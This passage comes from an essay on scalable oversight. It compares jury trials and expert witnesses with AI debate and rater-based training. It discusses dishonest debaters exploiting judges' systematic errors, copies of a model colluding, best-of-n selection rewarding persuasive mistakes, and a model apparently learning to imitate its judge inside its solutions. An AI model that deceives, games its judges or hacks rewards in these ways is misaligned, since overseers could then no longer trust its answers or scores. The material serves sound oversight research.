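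Buhl and colleagues suggest letting the debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. A debater knows more than a mediator and has a motive to object, but a dishonest debater would also try to block the claims that expose it. Someone would still have to rule on the objections.

In a recursive debate, such as the one about counting primes, the judge decides only the last of a series of smaller claims. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, calls for solutions to judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk. It leaves open how a jury should use its members' confidence, whether it should deliberate, and whether it should include AIs.

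A jury improves on a single judge only on claims that its members usually get right. If seven judges vote independently and each has a 75% chance of being right about a claim, the majority will be right 93% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only 29% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further. A dishonest debater will try to steer the debate toward claims that judges usually get wrong. Lawyers also choose which points to contest, but past events limit their choice, while a recursive debate may offer thousands of claims. In Carro and colleagues' tests of juries, debaters argued for fixed statements, so the tests do not cover this kind of steering.

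### A wider gap and a stranger witness

Both sides of a trial draw on knowledge that other people share. Jurors could not check Meadow's arithmetic about infant deaths, but the Royal Statistical Society could. If an AI's answer is beyond every living expert, nobody can check it, so jury research applies only to answers that the raters can't check but some experts can.

In experiments with AI models, oversight got harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grew. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker player oversees a stronger one: a debate, a simulated war game, the party game Mafia and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) found that,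 within one family of models, a system learned to exploit weaker judges faster than stronger ones.

Debate may not become steadily less helpful as the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows. Carro and colleagues cite 2024 research in which debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Debate may therefore help most when the gap is moderate, as it may be between jurors and expert witnesses, and between raters and today's systems on many subjects. Evidence from either setting would then overstate how reliable debate will be with much stronger systems.

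A human expert also resembles the jurors in ways that help them judge the expert. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness partly from tone, confidence and crispness. The agenda asks whether similar signals exist for AI models, perhaps inside the network instead of in its words. Jurors also know roughly which human abilities go together, so they can expect a statistician who explains regression well to add correctly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways. A rater who trusts an AI's answer because its previous one was excellent may be making an inference that works only for people.

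Developers can make up for some of this by questioning a model in ways no lawyer can question a witness. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, reword it, and keep the model from remembering its earlier answers. Contradictions between the answers would expose guessing, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Penalties for lying

Expert witnesses testify under oath, so lying is a crime. Courts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand tell experts that their duty to the court overrides any duty to the party who hired them. Experts also have careers and professional bodies to worry about. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that AI systems lack the social norms and institutions "that make delegation to human agents tolerably safe".

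Reputation and perjury law restrain expert witnesses less than they might seem to. In *The Law and Economics of the Economic Expert Witness* (1999), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, discussed the worry that paid experts are bound to be partisans. Reputation does not remove this worry, because lawyers may prefer a witness known for helping clients win. *Disorder in the Court* (2008), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes John Torkelson, a professional expert witness who pleaded guilty to perjury and admitted lying in hundreds of cases. Perjury law also does not cover experts who sincerely believe a flawed study or whose opinions drift toward the side that hired them.

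Developers can make penalties harsher and more certain. Suppose a lie gains g if nobody notices it and costs L if someone does, and that a check catches it with probability d. Lying loses on average when

dL > (1 − d)g.

If checks catch one lie in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain to deter lying. A court could rarely justify punishment on that scale, but a developer can set the reward to any number. Kenton and colleagues used a mild penalty of this kind for a simpler offense. When a debater failed to format its reasoning properly, they replaced its reward with −1, while an undisputed win was worth 1.

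However, if nobody can recognize a lie, d is zero and no penalty is large enough. Harsh penalties for the lies that auditors catch may also teach a system which lies they miss. AI training can therefore deter lying better than a court on questions that someone can check. On other questions it can do worse, because a court still has one safeguard, the witness's conscience.

### Copies as opponents

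Courts struggle with unequal advocates, since a rich party can hire a better lawyer and a more polished expert. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports a study of 20 AI models acting as judges. The stronger of two AI advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most unequal contests. A debate between two copies of one model avoids this problem because the two sides are evenly matched.

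Copies of a model also share blind spots. Two toxicologists from different laboratories may disagree about whether a method works, but if a model learned from its training data that the method is sound, neither copy will question it. Copies could cooperate with each other, whereas opposing experts usually have different employers. Kenton and colleagues split a fixed reward between the two debaters, which gives copies opposite incentives within a single debate. Copies that cared about something beyond that debate might still cooperate.

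Adding AI judges from different model families may not fix shared errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems using the verdicts of AI judges that had no answer key. The judges passed more and more solutions while accuracy stayed flat, and the wrong solutions also fooled judges from other model families. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. Its best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

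### A verdict and a score

Small shifts in opinion affect a score more than they affect a verdict. Kenton and colleagues had their AI judge cast eight separate votes on each solution and used the share of favorable votes as the reward, so six favorable votes gave a reward of 0.75. Any trick that won one more vote raised the reward by 0.125, regardless of how clear the case was.

Ordinary preference ratings also have no burden of proof, so the better of two bad answers still wins the comparison. Developers would have to build an equivalent. In the debate method that Buhl and colleagues consider, some questions get no answer because small changes in the judges' estimates would flip the result. This makes the system less useful but avoids a false answer.

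Buhl and colleagues also propose that developers use an AI-written research paper only if it survives every one of several debates. Suppose a flawed paper has a 50% chance of surviving each debate, a sound one has a 90% chance, and the debates are independent. Requiring five wins would let through 3% of flawed papers and 59% of sound ones. Requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt similarly allows more wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. But extra debates don't help if a flawed paper exploits an error that the judge makes every time.

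Random errors do less harm in AI training than in trials. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in judges' scores to average out over training, leaving only systematic ones. If a tired rater marks a few good answers down, thousands of other ratings will outweigh the mistake. But if a tired jury wrongly convicts a defendant, correct verdicts in other trials don't undo the conviction.

### Checking the judges against known answers

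Spencer had to estimate jury accuracy indirectly, but AI developers can test their raters on questions with known answers. If they plant 10,000 wrong answers among a million rated answers, they can measure how often raters approve wrong answers to within about one percentage point. Developers can also repeat the measurement throughout training to see whether the rate is rising.

This is probably the biggest point in favor of AI training, but it has limits. Buhl and colleagues warn that judges who do well in mathematics, where researchers can check them, may do worse on questions without known answers. They also say nobody yet knows how low the systematic error needs to be. The trained system itself may behave differently on the two kinds of question. It can easily tell a mathematics problem from a request for advice on research strategy, so rewarding honesty on the first may not make it more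 honest on the second.

Audits would be most useful if the test questions resembled questions whose answers can't be checked. For example, a developer could ask the AI to argue for a prediction about an experiment that researchers have run but not yet published, then compare the raters' judgments with the results. This check wouldn't be possible for an experiment that nobody will run for ten years.

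### When the judgment retrains the witness

Ratings used in training change the AI, whereas a jury's verdict does not change how the expert reasons or speaks. Training therefore acts as a search for outputs the rater approves of, including those the rater approves by mistake.

Suppose a developer has a system write 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the answer's quality and a persuasive error, which is how much better the answer looks than it is. Both vary independently between answers, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0. If their standard deviations are σ_q and σ_e, the expected quality of the winning answer is

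mσ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²),

where m is the expected highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, m is about 2.51. The table keeps the standard deviation of quality at 1.

| Answers to choose from | Standard deviation of the persuasive error | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
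| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

When errors vary as much as quality does, half of the winning output's score is error. If the standard deviation of the errors then doubles, the winning output's score rises by more than half and its quality falls by more than a third. A developer who saw only the scores would think the system had improved.

In this example, choosing from more answers still improves quality. Selection does more harm when a few answers contain a trick that works on the judge regardless of what else they say. Suppose one answer in a thousand has such a trick and always gets the top score. The chance that at least one answer has it is 0.5% among five answers and about 10% among 100. Among 10,000 it is almost certain, and the winner is then no better on average than an answer picked at random. The math model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment seems to have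 found such a trick when it learned to imitate the judge inside its own solutions.

Lawyers also select for persuasion when they consult several experts and call the most favorable one, a practice that Gelbach (2014) calls expert mining in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*. They then rehearse the expert, which in effect deliberately makes any errors in the testimony more persuasive. Verdicts also slowly shape the profession, since experts who help win cases tend to get hired again. In *The problem of biased experts, and blinding as a solution*, law professor Christopher Robertson treats the selection of experts as part of a broader bias in expert testimony and recommends blinding.

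Trials have the same problem, but at a much smaller scale. A lawyer may choose among five experts, as in the last row of the table, and sees a handful of verdicts a year. Each verdict depends on so many things that the lawyer can hardly tell which phrase worked. Training can compare thousands of answers to similar questions and adjust the system after each batch. An expert may also refuse to say something false, whereas training can change what the system is willing to say.

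In most of the jury experiments, researchers wrote the testimony without repeatedly revising it to fool as many people as possible. The results therefore show how lay judges cope with ordinary persuasion, as do experiments on AI raters at the start of training. The same judges would probably do worse against arguments selected over many rounds for how well they convince them.

Courts and developers can both try to correct for selection. Gelbach considers making parties disclose how many experts they consulted, so that jurors can discount the testimony of the one they hear. Developers already know how many answers they tried, but they would also need to know how much the persuasive errors vary to discount the winning answer's score correctly. Audits can estimate this only on questions with known correct answers.

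*More Convincing, Not More Correct* suggests instead that the judge work out its own answer before seeing the system's, which makes the judge harder to persuade of a plausible mistake. A rater could do this for moderately difficult questions. On a question that no rater can answer, an opposing system may help more, because it can search for flaws as hard as the first system searches for persuasive answers. But the opposing system's critiques go through selection too. Kenton and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gould and colleagues, who imitated debate training by keeping the best of several outputs. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's best critiques added little.

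### Answers that a machine can check

Some superhuman outputs can be checked for correctness without relying on lay judgment. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, and some of the proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. How persuasive a proof sounds has no effect on this check. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is much less work than following the proof. A proof that only a few specialists could follow may therefore be easier to supervise than a summary of a long meeting.

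Other automatic checks are less complete. Liu and colleagues note that a checker can accept outputs that miss the purpose of the task, such as a program that passes every test but does the wrong thing for its users. Correct code can also be too badly organized to maintain. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate can help with such "fuzzy" tasks, where an answer key isn't enough to judge quality.

Among the tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research, choices between competing values, and summaries of long documents or of everything a coding agent did. The rater's position depends on the task. When a question is mainly about values, such as how much privacy to give up for convenience, the rater is not a lay judge in the usual sense, because no expert has a better claim to decide. The Arizona jurors were in a similar position when they asked whether a driver had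 been careful enough.

Summaries and research reports are closer to Hand's problem, because a better-informed person could show that the rater is wrong. Software can do part of the rater's job, such as checking calculations, rerunning code and confirming that quotations are genuine. But it cannot easily tell whether a summary left out the most important event, or whether an experiment supports the AI's conclusion.
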